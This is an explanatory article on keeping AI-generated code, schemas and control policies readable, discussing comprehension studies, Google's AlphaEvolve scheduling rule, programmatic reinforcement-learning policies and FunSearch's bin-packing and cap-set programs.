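# Human-readable constraints on machine-generated code, schemas and control structures

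## What it means to keep machine-generated structures readable

A readability constraint requires a machine-generated structure to be in a form that a trained person can read. When people wrote nearly all software, this requirement rarely needed stating, because every program had at least one reader, its author. That changed with coding agents, AI systems that write and edit whole programs from instructions in ordinary language. In *How Do Practitioners Build SE Agents?* (Lyu, Williams and colleagues, 2026), one developer reports that a week's changes had grown from a few hundred lines to between 10,000 and 20,000. *A Case Study in Assuring AI-Written Software* (Ferris and Bonilla, 2026) cites this figure as a reason to look for controls other than reading every line.

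The constraint can apply to code, to schemas and to control policies. For code, take a function that gives the day of the week for a date, which a coding agent might well produce on request:

```python
def weekday(year, month, day):      # 0 means Sunday
    offset = [0, 3, 2, 5, 0, 3, 5, 1, 4, 6, 2, 4]
    if month < 3:
        year = year - 1
    return (year + year//4 - year//100 + year//400
            + offset[month - 1] + day) % 7
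```

A schema describes the fields, types and structure that data or messages must have. A clinic's schema for appointments might require a `patient_id` that is a whole number, a `start` that is a date and time, and a `minutes` between 5 and 120. Two AI systems that exchange appointments could drop the field names and send only the values in an agreed order. A person who opened the message would then have to guess what the values meant.

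A control policy is a rule that maps a system's current state to its next action. *Scheduling That Speaks* (2026) gives one for scheduling work. The policy adds a constant to five weighted measurements and, if the total is above zero, gives priority to the job with the most work remaining. The weight on available operations is +1.20 and the weight on variability in operation times is −1.84, so a person can see that the policy favours jobs with more work remaining when many operations are available and they take similar times. A neural policy, which is stored as the weights of a neural network, might make the same choice, but it would be hard to explain why.

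### Readable, understandable, checkable

A structure is *readable* if its notation, names and layout let a trained person follow it line by line. The weekday function passes easily. It is *understandable* if a trained person can say why it works and predict what it will do in new cases, and here many programmers would get stuck, because nothing on the page explains why the offsets run 0, 3, 2, 5. (The function treats the year as starting in March, so that the leap day falls at the very end. From March on, each offset is the one before it plus the length of the month just past, with whole weeks thrown away.)

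A structure is *checkable* if a person or program can decide whether it is correct, even without understanding it. The calendar repeats exactly every 400 years, or 146,097 days, so a computer can fully check a weekday function by comparing it with a known calendar on each of those days. This check works just as well on code that nobody would want to read. In *Back to the Future*, Wang and Barr (2026) showed five developers a compact weekday program with the month offsets hidden inside a string of characters. All five gave it the lowest possible rating, 1 out of 5.

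People can also understand a program without having a way to check it. Ferris and Bonilla mention the request for "a pretty website". A developer may know what every line of the page does and still have no test for whether it is pretty. Checking needs a specification, which states what a program must do separately from how it does it. It also needs a trusted base, the parts that must be correct for the check to be valid. For the weekday function, the trusted base includes the comparison program, the calendar it uses and the machine that runs it.

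Researchers who work on control policies mostly use the word "interpretable", which blurs these distinctions. *Evaluating Interpretable Reinforcement Learning by Distilling Policies into Programs* (2025) notes that the word has no agreed definition, though most researchers accept a core idea of "simulatability", which is roughly whether a person who sees the state can work out the action. It also compared many kinds of small programs that imitate expert neural networks, and found that no kind gave the best trade-off between interpretability and performance across tasks. Studies often lack evidence from actual readers. *Scheduling That Speaks* leaves tests with human subjects to future work, so its case for the scheduling rule rests on the rule's form.

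### What people use readability for

Governability is people's ability to review, predict, repair, change and answer for a system. People have traditionally relied on reading for all five, though it has served some of them rather poorly.

Reviewers read code to catch faults before release, but they miss many. *Accountable Algorithms* (Kroll, Huey and colleagues, 2017) gives the example of Heartbleed, a security flaw that threatened most internet users. It came from a common programming error, passed an open-source review, and went unnoticed in public code for two years. The usual alternative is testing, which means running the program on chosen inputs and comparing the results with the expected ones.

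Ferris and Bonilla followed a woman without software training who ran a healthcare platform that agents had written. Instead of reading the code, she relied on tests, a second agent that reviewed each change in a fresh session, a private copy of the system where she could try things, and the final say over release. This worked well for what she could see on a screen, but less well for what she couldn't. Several backup monitors confirmed that intermediate steps had happened without establishing that a usable backup existed, and one report calculated its pass rate only from checks that had returned a result, leaving out the missing ones. She began deliberately recreating known failures to see whether the tests would catch them.

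**Finding faults.** When a running system goes wrong, an engineer reads the code to find out where. Programmers can make this easier with assertions, which are statements that stop the program as soon as an expected condition fails. Operators can also add monitors that watch the program from outside, but monitors can be faulty too. One on the healthcare platform classified legitimate long-running work as a failure and disrupted operations by repeatedly attempting an automatic repair.

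Kroll and colleagues say that source code is a very limited guide to how a program will behave, partly because behaviour can depend on the time of day or on the version of some other program. Where it is feasible, a machine-checked proof is a much better guide because it shows in advance that the program meets its specification on every input. However, the proof doesn't help if the specification is wrong.

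Another option is to translate the structure into a readable form. *Programmatically Interpretable Reinforcement Learning* (2018) describes a method that trains a neural policy to drive a simulated racing car and then searches for a short program that behaves like it. Formal proof methods can work on such a program. The program shows readers what controls the car only if it replaces the network; otherwise it is a description of the network that may be wrong.

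Reading seems hardest to replace when someone has to change a generated structure. Lyu and colleagues use the term "comprehension debt" for code that a team accepts before its developers can explain, modify or safely maintain it. Some teams respond by handing maintenance back to the AI, so they need dependable access to an AI for as long as they keep the code. Control policies raise the same issue. *Interpretable and Editable Programmatic Tree Policies for Reinforcement Learning* (2024) presents policies as small Python programs so that experts can edit them directly.

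**Assigning responsibility.** A court or regulator may want to know what rule a system applied and who chose it. Kroll and colleagues argue that publishing source code is often neither necessary nor sufficient for this. Someone selected for a tax audit can read the published rule and still not know whether it was used to select them. Kroll and colleagues propose designing systems that can prove they applied an announced rule consistently, even if parts of the rule stay secret. Such a proof does not show whether the rule was a good one.

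All of these uses assume that somebody reads the generated output. Balepur, Baumler and colleagues (2026), in *(Im)Paired Programming*, tested what happens when people mostly don't. They asked 54 computer science students to build a variant of tic-tac-toe as a web page. Half used an agent that edited their code directly, and half used a chatbot that gave only short generic snippets, so they had to write the code themselves. The agent group finished faster and more accurately but scored much lower on questions about their own code. When everyone had to extend their program without the agent, the agent group did only slightly better, and they did worse after adjusting for the better code they started from.

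Within the agent group, students whose code had fewer lines and a smaller share of comments understood it better, though with 27 people the evidence is only suggestive. A readability constraint makes understanding possible, but someone still has to review the code. Students who accepted the agent's edits file by file scored 0.78 on comprehension, against 0.62 for those who let edits through automatically. The first group also had somewhat stronger backgrounds, but still scored below the chatbot group's average. One participant said that the comments showed where to add new features, but that not having fully reviewed the code made the whole much harder to understand.

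### How well readability can be measured

The most direct way to measure readability is to ask people. *Reassessing Java Code Readability Models with a Human-Centered Approach* (Sergeyuk, Serova and colleagues, 2024) summarises a study in which Raymond Buse and Westley Weimer had about 120 students rate 100 snippets of Java code from 1 to 5, then trained a model to predict the ratings from 25 features of the code. The model's predictions had a correlation of 0.63 with the average rating, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is none. Later researchers tried models with three features, then 104, then a neural network that chooses its own features.

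Complexity metrics are calculated from the code itself, without human raters. Cyclomatic complexity, for example, counts the independent paths through a program, so each extra `if` adds one. These metrics are easy to compute and widely used, but they correlate poorly with human comprehension. *The Mind Is a Powerful Place* (2020) cites an investigation of 121 metrics in which none correlated significantly with measured comprehension. A newer metric, Cognitive Complexity, does better. *An Empirical Validation of Cognitive Complexity* (2020) used about 24,000 evaluations of 427 snippets and found that the metric correlates with how long people take to understand code and how difficult they say it is. The results were mixed for whether people answered questions about the code correctly.

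People misjudge their own understanding of code. In *Verifier Warnings Do Not Improve Comprehensibility Prediction*, De Silva, Kellogg and Chaparro (2026) reused data from 63 students and developers who read Java methods, said whether they understood them, and answered three questions about each. Participants claimed to understand in 69.1% of 440 judgements and got at least two answers right in 48.9%. In 20.2%, they claimed to understand but got fewer than two right. The researchers also tried to predict such results from the code and the reader's experience, but 47% of their models did worse than a naive baseline. Adding the number of false alarms that formal verification tools raise on the code didn't help. So code that is hard for a verifier to check is not reliably hard for people to understand, which is another reason to treat checkability and understandability as separate properties.

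Readers also disagree with each other. Sergeyuk and colleagues had 390 programmers judge the readability of 120 Java snippets that ChatGPT had written. Agreement was 0.14, where 0 is chance and 1 is unanimity, and only 0.16 among advanced programmers. Of four established readability models, one correlated moderately with the majority verdict (0.33) and the other three had correlations close to zero. An average over many raters can be stable even when individuals differ this much, which is probably why models do better at predicting averages. But a review team has two or three readers, and an average is a poor guide to their individual judgments.

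More recent tools are better but still not good. Across 1,100 human-rated samples, Wang and Barr report an average correlation of 0.54 for the strongest earlier method and 0.63 for their own. Four established models placed the compact weekday program, which all five developers rated at the bottom, between the 74th and 92nd percentiles for readability. Asking a language model directly also gives inconsistent results. GPT-6.1 Sol's scores had a correlation of 0.76 with human ratings on one set of samples and 0.21 on another. Mokhova, Dutta and colleagues (2026), in *Subjective Code Preferences in Experts and Large Language Models*, collected the preferences of 73 experts on about 3,000 pairs of snippets and gave the same pairs to language models. The models often chose one option from a description, such as "more comments", and the opposite one when they saw the code. Some also changed their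 answer when the order of the options changed.

A minimum readability score would therefore be a weak constraint, because an agent could meet it with code like the compact weekday program.

### How readable model-written code is

*Characterizing Readability Issue Patterns and the Role of Prompt Design* (Ye, Ran and colleagues, May 2026) compared the readability of model-written and human-written Python on 2,735 tasks, 1,000 from open-source projects and 1,735 from LeetCode, a site of programming puzzles. The human solutions all dated from before 2022, and the models were GPT-5, Claude 4.6, DeepSeek-V4, Gemini 3 and Qwen 3.5. The model's version scored higher than the human one in 57% of pairs on the open-source tasks and 51% on the puzzles. The difference is statistically detectable but small.

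The faults differed more than the scores did. Two of the researchers read a sample of 1,000 pairs, using the best-scoring model version for each task, and labelled the faults in the less readable member of each pair.

| Fault | Human-written | Model-written |
|---|---|---|
| Missing comments | 60 | 10 |
| Inconsistent style | 58 | 15 |
| Excessive complexity | 41 | 48 |
| Redundant comments | 3 | 24 |

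The human version was less readable in 733 of the 1,000 pairs, so the raw counts probably understate how much more often model-written code is excessively complex. Model-written code also had unexplained calls to unfamiliar libraries, several variables for the same purpose, and unnecessary blank lines.

The finding about faults is more trustworthy than the overall scores because it comes from people reading code. The scores come from a model trained on 360 older snippets, 74% of which it classified correctly. The model uses the same families of features as the models that Sergeyuk and colleagues found to match programmers' judgements weakly or not at all. "Similar overall" is therefore only a rough result, and it applies to single functions of up to about 100 lines, not to how a large system fits together.

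Asking agents to tidy up afterwards may not help much. Horikawa, Horikawa and colleagues (2026), in *Do AI Agents Really Improve Code Readability?*, examined 403 changes that agents had described as improving readability or clarity. Cyclomatic complexity rose in 42.7% of them and fell in only 9.7%. The maintainability index, a composite of several such counts, got worse in 56.1%. Because these metrics track comprehension poorly, the results don't show that people found the code harder to read. However, 71.5% of the changes made the code longer, and longer code with more comments was associated with poorer understanding among Balepur and colleagues' students.

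### Capability lost and governability gained

Whether to impose a readability constraint depends on how much it reduces capability and how much easier it makes the system to govern. The loss of capability may be close to zero where a short program performs as well as a neural network. Elsewhere it is measurable, as with the legibility tax, the accuracy lost when developers train a model to give solutions that are easy to check as well as correct. The benefit depends on whether anyone will read the result and on how much oversight tests, proofs and monitors already provide.

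Some people expect readable code to stop mattering, just as programmers stopped reading machine instructions once they trusted their compilers. Practice so far is mixed. Google engineers kept a scheduling rule as seven lines of code that anyone on the team could read, while the designers of an aircraft collision-avoidance system replaced written rules with a computed table.

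## Scheduling rules written as code instead of neural networks

Google runs its data centres with Borg, a system that assigns computing jobs to machines. Each job needs a certain amount of processor capacity (CPU) and memory. Poor assignments waste capacity, because a machine that runs out of memory can't take more jobs, and any CPU it still has free is "stranded".

Borg gives every suitable machine a score and picks a high-scoring one. *A Taxonomy of Schedulers* (2025) describes how the scoring rule changed. The first version spread work evenly across machines, which made it hard to fit in large jobs later. Best fit, the opposite approach, packs jobs very tightly. Google moved to a hybrid meant to reduce stranded resources. Google's AI lab, DeepMind, then used language models to search for a better rule.

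### How AlphaEvolve found the rule

AlphaEvolve is a coding agent that improves programs by trial and error. Novikov, Vũ and colleagues (2025), in *AlphaEvolve*, explain how it works. A person supplies a starting program, marks the parts that may change, and writes an evaluation function that runs any version of the program and returns a score. AlphaEvolve then repeats four steps:

1. It takes some earlier programs from a database and puts them in a prompt, along with their scores.
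2. A language model proposes a change, usually as a piece of existing code and its replacement.
3. The evaluation function scores the new program. Easy tests can come first, so that faulty versions drop out early.
4. The new program goes into the database. The database favours high scorers but keeps some variety, so that the search doesn't get stuck on one idea.

For Borg, the search started from the rule already in production. A simulator of Google's data centres evaluated candidate rules using historical snapshots of workloads and capacity. A rule could score well by fitting quirks in those snapshots, so the engineers also tested the new rule on recent workloads that the search had not used. It beat the production rule, and Google rolled it out to the whole fleet.

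Measurements after the rollout agreed with the simulator. On average, the new rule recovers 0.7% of Google's computing resources, which would otherwise go to waste. When Google DeepMind's *AlphaEvolve* (2025) announced the result that May, the rule had been in production for over a year.

Requiring the answer to be code was a mild readability constraint. AlphaEvolve can produce programs of several hundred lines, and has worked on compiler output that engineers rarely edit by hand. Its users can have a language model grade each program for simplicity and count that towards the score. Novikov and colleagues don't mention doing so for Borg, but the rule was still only seven lines long.

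### What a reader can learn from it

Let c be the CPU that a job needs divided by the CPU that the machine has free, and let m be the same ratio for memory. The rule is:

```
score = -(c + m + m/c + c/m)
```

Here are the scores of three machines for which the ratios differ:

| c | m | c + m | m/c + c/m | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 1.0 | 2.0 | −3.0 |
| 0.9 | 0.9 | 1.8 | 2.0 | −3.8 |
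| 0.2 | 0.8 | 1.0 | 4.25 | −5.25 |

The third machine ranks last because the job would use its CPU and memory unevenly. The sum m/c + c/m is exactly 2 when c equals m and greater than 2 otherwise, because the excess, (m − c)²/cm, is never negative. Balanced use avoids stranding one resource for lack of the other. If a job takes half of a machine's free CPU and half of its free memory, the remainder has the same proportions as before. If it takes 20% of the free CPU and 80% of the free memory, the machine has a lot of CPU left but little memory.

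Between two balanced machines, the choice depends only on c + m, and the rule picks the emptier one. It therefore tends to spread work out, as Borg's first rule did, though balance usually matters more. An engineer who noticed this might want to check whether large jobs were again becoming hard to place.

A careful reader would also spot a possible bug. If a job requested no CPU, c would be zero and m/c would divide by zero. A job that requested no memory would cause the same problem. Such jobs may never reach the rule, or other code may handle them, but the published function doesn't guard against them.

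The variable names are a bigger source of confusion. The published code calls the two ratios `cpu_residual` and `mem_residual`. A residual is normally what is left over (1 − c), but these variables hold the share that the job would use. Someone who trusted the names would misread c + m as the room left over and think the rule favours machines with little room left after the job arrives.

A reader of the code can predict how the rule will rank any set of machines and can see roughly why that reduces waste, but the code doesn't show why these four terms, all with equal weight, work so well. The evidence that the rule recovers 0.7% comes from the simulator and the fleet. Novikov and colleagues describe the function as tailored to Google's workloads and capacity, so it might do worse at a company with a different mix of jobs. If memory became scarcer, an engineer could easily give m more weight,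 but would have to rerun the simulator to find out whether the change helped.

### What a bad score could do

Borg first finds the machines that are available and able to run a job, then uses the rule only to rank them. Even a badly wrong score therefore can't put a job on a machine that lacks room for it. Novikov and colleagues call the resulting decisions "effectively correct by construction".

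This protection does not depend on the scoring rule being readable. If a neural network produced the scores, Borg would still consider only suitable machines, so every placement would still be valid. The argument for code over a network must therefore be based on performance, or on how easily engineers can debug and change the rule.

A bad rule could still waste capacity, and an average may not show it. Karimi, Bostandoost and colleagues (2026), in *Robustness Starts with the Objective*, had Claude Opus 5 write rules that decide which requests to accept into a limited batch on a graphics processor, without knowing how many more will come. When the search aimed for the best average, its rules did 29.8% better on average than accepting requests in order of arrival. But they did worse than that on 7.5% of the request streams, and across the worst 5% of streams they were 9.2% worse on average.

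The reason was visible in the code. The rules turned away low-value requests to save capacity for better ones, and that capacity went unused if the stream ended early. The researchers then scored candidate rules by averaging their worst 5% of results relative to the baseline. The average gain fell to 12.3%, but the new rules did worse than the baseline on fewer than 0.01% of streams.

There is no sign that the Borg rule has a similar weakness. But Google has published only the fleet-wide average, so outsiders can't tell whether some data centres or kinds of work did worse under it.

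### Would a neural network have done better?

According to the white paper by Novikov and colleagues, Google chose AlphaEvolve over deep reinforcement learning, which trains a neural network through trial and reward. They write that AlphaEvolve's code performed better and was easier to interpret, debug, predict and deploy.

Pushmeet Kohli, a vice president of research at Google DeepMind and a co-author of the white paper, said in the Sequoia Capital interview *DeepMind’s Pushmeet Kohli on AI’s Scientific Revolution* that engineers would rather have a piece of code than a neural network deciding which workloads go to which computers. A typical reinforcement learning agent "might get better results" on data-centre scheduling, he said, but it would be less interpretable: "if something breaks, then you don't know how you debug this thing".

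The two accounts don't strictly conflict. Kohli was explaining why the team began searching for programs, and was talking about what a network might do. The white paper describes a choice Google made. Perhaps the network Google considered was worse than the code, but a better network was possible.

Google has published no figures comparing the rule with a neural network, so nobody outside the company can say whether choosing readable code reduced performance, or by how much. The 0.7% figure is the gain over Borg's previous scoring rule, not over a network. Kohli's remark suggests that engineers would give up some performance for a rule they can debug, though it doesn't indicate how much.

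Google has since extended the approach. According to Google DeepMind's *AlphaEvolve* (2026), the agent is now a core part of the company's infrastructure. It found better rules for deciding what to keep in fast memory and cut extra writes in Google's Spanner database by 20%. It also proposed a chip circuit that Jeff Dean, the lab's chief scientist, called "counterintuitive". Engineers can still read such a design but may find it harder to understand than the Borg rule.

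### Programs and networks on the same scheduling problems

Researchers have published controlled comparisons for a related task, job-shop scheduling. Each job is a fixed sequence of operations, and each operation needs a particular machine for a known time. Each machine can do only one operation at a time, and the goal is to finish all the jobs as soon as possible. Factories often use simple dispatching rules, such as "take the job whose next operation is shortest".

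*Scheduling That Speaks*, from May 2026, introduces ProRL, a method that writes short programs for switching between five such rules. The rules pick the job that arrived first, or the job with the shortest next operation, the most operations left, the most work left, or the fewest operations left. A program is either a single rule or an if-else statement whose branches are themselves programs.

The policy quoted in the previous section is the first condition of one of these programs. If that condition fails, the program uses another weighted sum of the same five measurements to choose between the job with the fewest operations left and the job with the shortest next operation. The whole program contains twelve numbers.

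ProRL searches on two levels. On the outer level, it makes variants of the current best program by choosing a point in it at random and replacing everything below that point. On the inner level, it tunes the weights of each variant. It runs some schedules, fits a statistical model of how the weights affect the finishing time, and uses the model to pick the next weights to try. The next round then starts from the best program.

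The researchers limited programs to four levels of nesting because large programs are hard for people to understand. This limit is the readability constraint, and they derive a bound on what it can cost:

```
loss ≤ (L_V + L_Q) / (1 − γ) × r^d
```

Here d is the depth of nesting and γ, which is below 1, is the discount on later rewards. L_V limits how sharply the value of a situation can change between similar situations, and L_Q does the same for the value of an action. The bound assumes that each condition splits the possible situations so that neither part is larger than r times the whole, where r is below 1. If r were 0.5, each extra level would halve the bound. The loss is measured against the best possible way of choosing among the five rules, so a scheduler that isn't restricted to those rules could do better still.

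For a direct comparison, the researchers trained a small neural network to choose among the same five rules using the same five measurements. Both methods had 10,000 practice runs on each problem. The table shows how many per cent longer their schedules were than the best known ones for four of the sixteen problem sizes in the two main benchmark sets.

| Jobs × machines | Best single rule | Network choosing rules | ProRL | Best neural scheduler | CP-SAT |
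|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 15 × 15 | 17.7 | 17.0 | 9.1 | 6.5 | 0.0 |
| 30 × 20 | 23.4 | 20.8 | 14.9 | 12.7 | 2.8 |
| 50 × 15 | 15.5 | 14.0 | 5.8 | 2.7 | 0.0 |
| 100 × 20 | 7.7 | 7.1 | 1.0 | 1.7 | 3.9 |

ProRL beat the rule-choosing network on all sixteen problem sizes, with far less training. After 100 training runs, which took about 50 seconds, its schedules for the 15 × 15 problems were 13.6% longer than the best known, while the network's were 17.0% longer after 10,000 runs.

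ProRL's advantage over the network may come as much from how it searches as from its use of programs. The network received a reward only at the end of each schedule, and the researchers think that this made it hard to learn which decisions had mattered. ProRL avoids the problem by comparing whole programs on their final results, and a network trained in a similar way might close some of the gap. The program format isn't enough by itself, since programs with random structure and weights did worse on the 15 × 15 problems than choosing a rule at random each time.

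The "best neural scheduler" column is for networks that aren't limited to the five rules. They choose operations directly or improve complete schedules, and their figures come from their own papers. The best of them beat ProRL on 13 of the 16 sizes, by 0.1 to 3.1 percentage points, so the readable policy did lose a little performance here.

The true loss may be larger, because ProRL searched for a new program for every problem, while some of the networks can handle new problems without retraining. The results show that a good short program usually exists for a given problem, but not that one program would keep working as a factory's orders change.

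CP-SAT, a general-purpose solver given an hour per problem, outperformed ProRL on every problem size in the table except the largest. It produces a schedule rather than a policy, so there is no rule to read or edit. But a schedule is easy to check, and a factory that only needs a good plan for tomorrow and can wait an hour for it may not need a readable policy.

### Earlier comparisons on driving and games

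Kohli had worked on this trade-off before, as a co-author of *Programmatically Interpretable Reinforcement Learning*, the 2018 work on imitating a neural racing driver with a short program. The researchers gave the search a template for programs that could switch between standard feedback controllers. These controllers set the steering or acceleration based on how far a sensor reading is from its target, how far off it has been recently, and how fast it is changing.

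The search also had each candidate program drive, recorded the situations it got into, and added the network's action in each situation to the examples to imitate. Without these extra examples, or without the template, the search found no program that could finish the race within the twelve-hour limit.

*Verifiable Reinforcement Learning via Policy Extraction* (Bastani, Pu and Solar-Lezama, 2018) uses decision trees instead. A decision tree is a series of yes-or-no questions about the current state that ends in an action. The paper's method, VIPER, also imitates a trained network, but it concentrates on the states where a mistake would lose the most reward. It weights each state by the network's expected reward from that state minus its expected reward after the worst available action. In the video game Pong, a few moments decide each point. With this weighting, VIPER needed a tree of 769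 nodes to play perfectly, while a standard imitation method needed 7,967.

| Task | Readable policy | Its result | Network's result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pong (points) | tree, 769 nodes | 21 | 21 |
| Balancing a pole on a cart (reward) | tree, 3 nodes | 200 | 200 |
| Simulated running robot (reward) | tree, 9,757 nodes | 4,014 | 4,189 |
| Easier race track (lap time) | short program | 61.6 s | 54.3 s |
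| Harder race track (lap time) | short program | 158.9 s | 109.7 s |

The trees matched the networks on Pong and pole-balancing, where a policy uses only a few measurements to choose between two or three actions. They did worse on tasks that require continuous control. The running robot's performance fell by 4%, and the racing programs were 13% and 45% slower. The Borg rule looks more like the easy cases, since it uses only four numbers. A network with the same four numbers probably wouldn't have done much better. One that also used the history of each machine might have, but it would have been solving a different problem.

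The table also shows that decision trees aren't always readable. *Interpretable and Editable Programmatic Tree Policies for Reinforcement Learning* points out that anyone can trace which conditions in a large VIPER tree led to an action, but people can't work through a deep tree themselves. The running robot's policy lost some performance, and with 9,757 nodes it was still too large for a person to follow. Bastani and colleagues wanted policies that a computer could verify, so this wasn't a failure by their own standard.

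The racing programs seemed to have one clear performance advantage. They finished all four tracks they had not trained on, while the networks crashed on every one. In *Common Benchmarks Undervalue the Generalization Power of Programmatic Policies*, Rajabpour, Aghakasiri and colleagues (2025) suspected that the programs coped because they drove more slowly, so the researchers retrained the networks with half the reward for forward speed.

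On the easier training track, 13 of 30 cautious networks learned to complete a lap, and of those 13, 76% finished one new track and 69% the other. On the harder training track, only 4 of 15 learned to complete a lap, but all four then finished both new tracks. So caution explains much of the programs' success on new tracks, and readability itself probably doesn't. The programs still look more dependable, because most of the cautious networks never learned to complete a lap of the training track.

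Rajabpour and colleagues think programs have an advantage on tasks that need organised memory. In a sparse maze where the solver has to keep track of the cells it has visited, networks mostly failed even on small maps. FunSearch, AlphaEvolve's predecessor, wrote a standard search algorithm that works on maps of any size, although its program could jump between distant cells.

The best example of what people can do with a readable policy comes from a simplified version of Pong. VIPER produced a 31-node tree that played perfectly in testing. Bastani and colleagues then used an automatic solver to check whether it could ever lose, and found that when the ball started near the edge of the screen, the paddle could swing back and forth and miss it. They examined the case by hand, found the part of the tree that chose a bad action, and added one node at the top to choose a safer one. The solver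 then proved that the repaired tree never loses. Each check took less than five seconds.

The original network didn't have this particular fault. But the researchers had no way of knowing whether it had others.

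## Bin-packing rules that experts could read but not explain

Placing jobs on machines resembles bin packing, an older problem in computer science. Items of different sizes have to go into as few bins of equal capacity as possible. In the online version, the items arrive one at a time, and each has to go into a bin before anyone knows the size of the next.

The two standard rules are simple. First fit puts each item in the first bin with room for it, and best fit puts it in the fullest bin with room for it. Suppose that bins hold 150 and items range from 20 to 100. Bin A has 70 free, bin B has 100 free, and items of 55, 70 and 45 arrive:

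| Item | Best fit | A better choice |
|---|---|---|
| 55 | A, leaving 15 | B, leaving 45 |
| 70 | B, leaving 30 | A, leaving 0 |
| 45 | a new bin | B, leaving 0 |

Best fit's first move wastes 15 units because no item is small enough to fill the gap. A rule designed for this range of sizes could avoid such gaps.

### How FunSearch wrote its rules

Romera-Paredes, Barekatain and colleagues (2023), in *Mathematical discoveries from program search with large language models*, used FunSearch, AlphaEvolve's predecessor, to look for better rules. FunSearch runs a similar loop, but the language model rewrites only one function, which scores each bin for the next item. People write the rest of the program, which puts the item in the highest-scoring bin. The search starts from best fit and takes around a million attempts.

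When several programs have the same results, FunSearch favours the shorter ones in its next prompts. Romera-Paredes and colleagues argue that good solutions to structured problems usually have short descriptions, so a search for short programs can handle larger problems. In one of their mathematical results, a program of only a few lines generates a set of more than 200,000 vectors. They also found that FunSearch's programs "tend to be interpretable", meaning easier to read and understand than a list of numbers.

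In *Using a large language model to generate program mutations*, the computer scientist Ernest Davis (2024) doubts that shortness explains much of the success. For the main mathematical problem, a program of about 40 lines could find the exact answer by trying every possibility, although it would take an impractically long time. A search that aimed for the shortest program would end up with something like that.

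FunSearch's bin-packing rules did well on the kinds of problem they were evolved for. The table shows how many more bins were used than a theoretical minimum, as a percentage. The uniform item sizes are spread evenly from 20 to 100. The Weibull item sizes follow a hump-shaped distribution, mostly between 20 and 65, and their bins hold 100.

| Problems | First fit | Best fit | FunSearch |
|---|---|---|---|
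| Uniform, smallest set | 6.42 | 5.81 | 5.30 |
| Uniform, largest set | 5.23 | 4.94 | 2.47 |
| Weibull, 5,000 items | 4.23 | 3.98 | 0.68 |
| Weibull, 100,000 items | 4.00 | 3.79 | 0.03 |

### What mathematicians learned from the cap set programs

The best evidence that people can learn from such code comes from the cap set problem in pure mathematics. The problem concerns points with n coordinates, each of which is 0, 1 or 2. Three points form a line if, in every coordinate, their values are all the same or all different. A cap set is a set of points that contains no line, and the problem is to find the largest one. Mathematicians know its exact size only for n up to 6.

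FunSearch found a cap set of 512 points in eight dimensions, beating the previous record of 496. Only 4 of 140 runs succeeded. The scoring function depended on whether matching positions from the two ends of a point had equal values. From this, the researchers worked out an explicit description of the set and noticed that it resembled the Hill cap, a classical set of 112 points in six dimensions.

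A second result concerns the size of the largest cap set in n dimensions, which grows roughly like Cⁿ. Mathematicians knew that C was between 2.2180 and 2.756. They usually raise the lower bound by finding a large "admissible set", a kind of recipe for combining small cap sets into big ones. FunSearch found one with 12 coordinates, which raised the bound to 2.2184.

When the researchers read the scoring function, they saw that it treated the 12 coordinates as four groups of three. They checked the set itself and found that rotating the values within any group left it unchanged. To see the pattern more clearly, they ran another search that rewarded functions for describing the set more closely. The resulting function was longer but easier to learn from, so a shorter function isn't always easier to understand.

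They then searched only for sets with this symmetry. There are far fewer of these, so the search could go up to 24 coordinates, and it raised the bound to 2.2202. Davis gives 99.99% of the credit for this step to the mathematician Jordan Ellenberg, a co-author, but agrees that it depended on FunSearch producing code that people could read.

Other researchers have built on both results. *X-evolve* (2025) searched for symmetric sets with 27 coordinates and reached a lower bound of 2.2203 for C. Lu (2026), in *A Constructive Lower Bound for the Growth Constant of Ternary Cap Sets*, has since used a different construction to prove that C is above 2.2292. Holden (2026), in *Large caps in F₃⁹ and F₃¹¹*, showed that a general method turns the Hill cap into FunSearch's 512-point set. The same method, applied to a known seven-dimensional set, gives 1,104 points in nine dimensions, where the record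 had been 1,082. This general explanation of where the 512 points come from was found almost three years after the readable description of them, with some help from a newer AI system.

### Reading the bin-packing rules

Julien Herrmann and Guillaume Pallez, who study algorithms and scheduling in France, tried to learn something similar from the bin-packing rules. Herrmann and Pallez (2025), in *An In-depth Study of LLM Contributions to the Bin Packing Problem*, began with the rule for uniform sizes. It is a list of conditions on how much space the bin would have left:

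| Space left | Score |
|---|---|
| 0–2 | 4 |
| 3 | 3 |
| 4–5 | 2 |
| 6–7 | 1 |
| 8–9 | 0.9 |
| 10–12 | 0.95 |
| 13–15 | 0.97 |
| 16–21 | 0.98 |
| 22 or more | 0.99 |

An empty bin is always available and always scores 0.99, so the rule never picks a bin that would have between 8 and 21 left. Replacing the four scores for that range with zero wouldn't change which bins the rule picks, even though they look carefully tuned. The rule makes the better choices in the example at the start of this section.

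Herrmann and Pallez simplified the rule to two steps: use best fit if some bin would have at most 7 left, and otherwise use first fit among the bins that would have more than 21 left. The simplified rule used the same number of bins as the original on 68.8% of test problems and never differed by more than one. They suggested that it works because it closes bins only when they are nearly full. No item is smaller than 20, so a bin with less than 20 left is effectively closed. The rule needs many items to be useful, and best fit did better with fewer than 90.

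The rule for Weibull sizes is shorter but much harder to understand. With the variables renamed, it is:

```python
score = (free - max(free))**2 / size + free**2 / size**2 + free**2 / size**3
score[free > size] *= -1
score[1:] -= score[:-1]
```

Here `free` lists the free space in each bin that has room for the item. The first line gives a score that almost always falls as free space rises. The second makes the score negative unless the item fits exactly. If the code stopped there, it would choose an exact fit when one existed and otherwise open a new bin.

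The last line subtracts from each bin's score the score of the bin before it in the list. Here is what that does to an item of size 50 when one bin has 60 free, another has 80 free and the third is empty:

| Order of bins (free space) | Scores before last line | Final scores | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60, 80, 100 | −33.5, −10.6, −4.1 | −33.5, 22.9, 6.5 | the bin with 80 free |
| 80, 60, 100 | −10.6, −33.5, −4.1 | −10.6, −22.9, 29.4 | the empty bin |

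Putting the same bins in a different order changes the rule's decision, and nothing in the problem explains why order should matter. *Ballad* (2026), which is about choosing between language models for this kind of search, reproduces the rule unchanged and describes its last line as a "neighbour-difference smoothing pass", which doesn't explain why the line helps.

Herrmann and Pallez write that at this line they could no longer interpret the rule from its code alone, so they ran it on 50,000 items and compared each decision with that of worst fit, which chooses the emptiest bin already in use. The decisions usually matched, but the evolved rule often opened a new bin when worst fit would have left less than about 20 free. They summarize the rule as taking an exact fit if it can, otherwise using worst fit among bins that would keep more than about 20 free, and otherwise opening a new bin.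 The threshold does not appear in the code, and the summary is only approximate. In the example above, following it would mean choosing the bin with 80 free both times.

They also found it hard to explain why a rule from EoH works. EoH is a later search method in which the model writes a plain-language description of each idea alongside the code. The rule doesn't depend on the order of the bins, but it combines exponentials, a square root and a bonus for bins with more than four times as much free space as the item needs.

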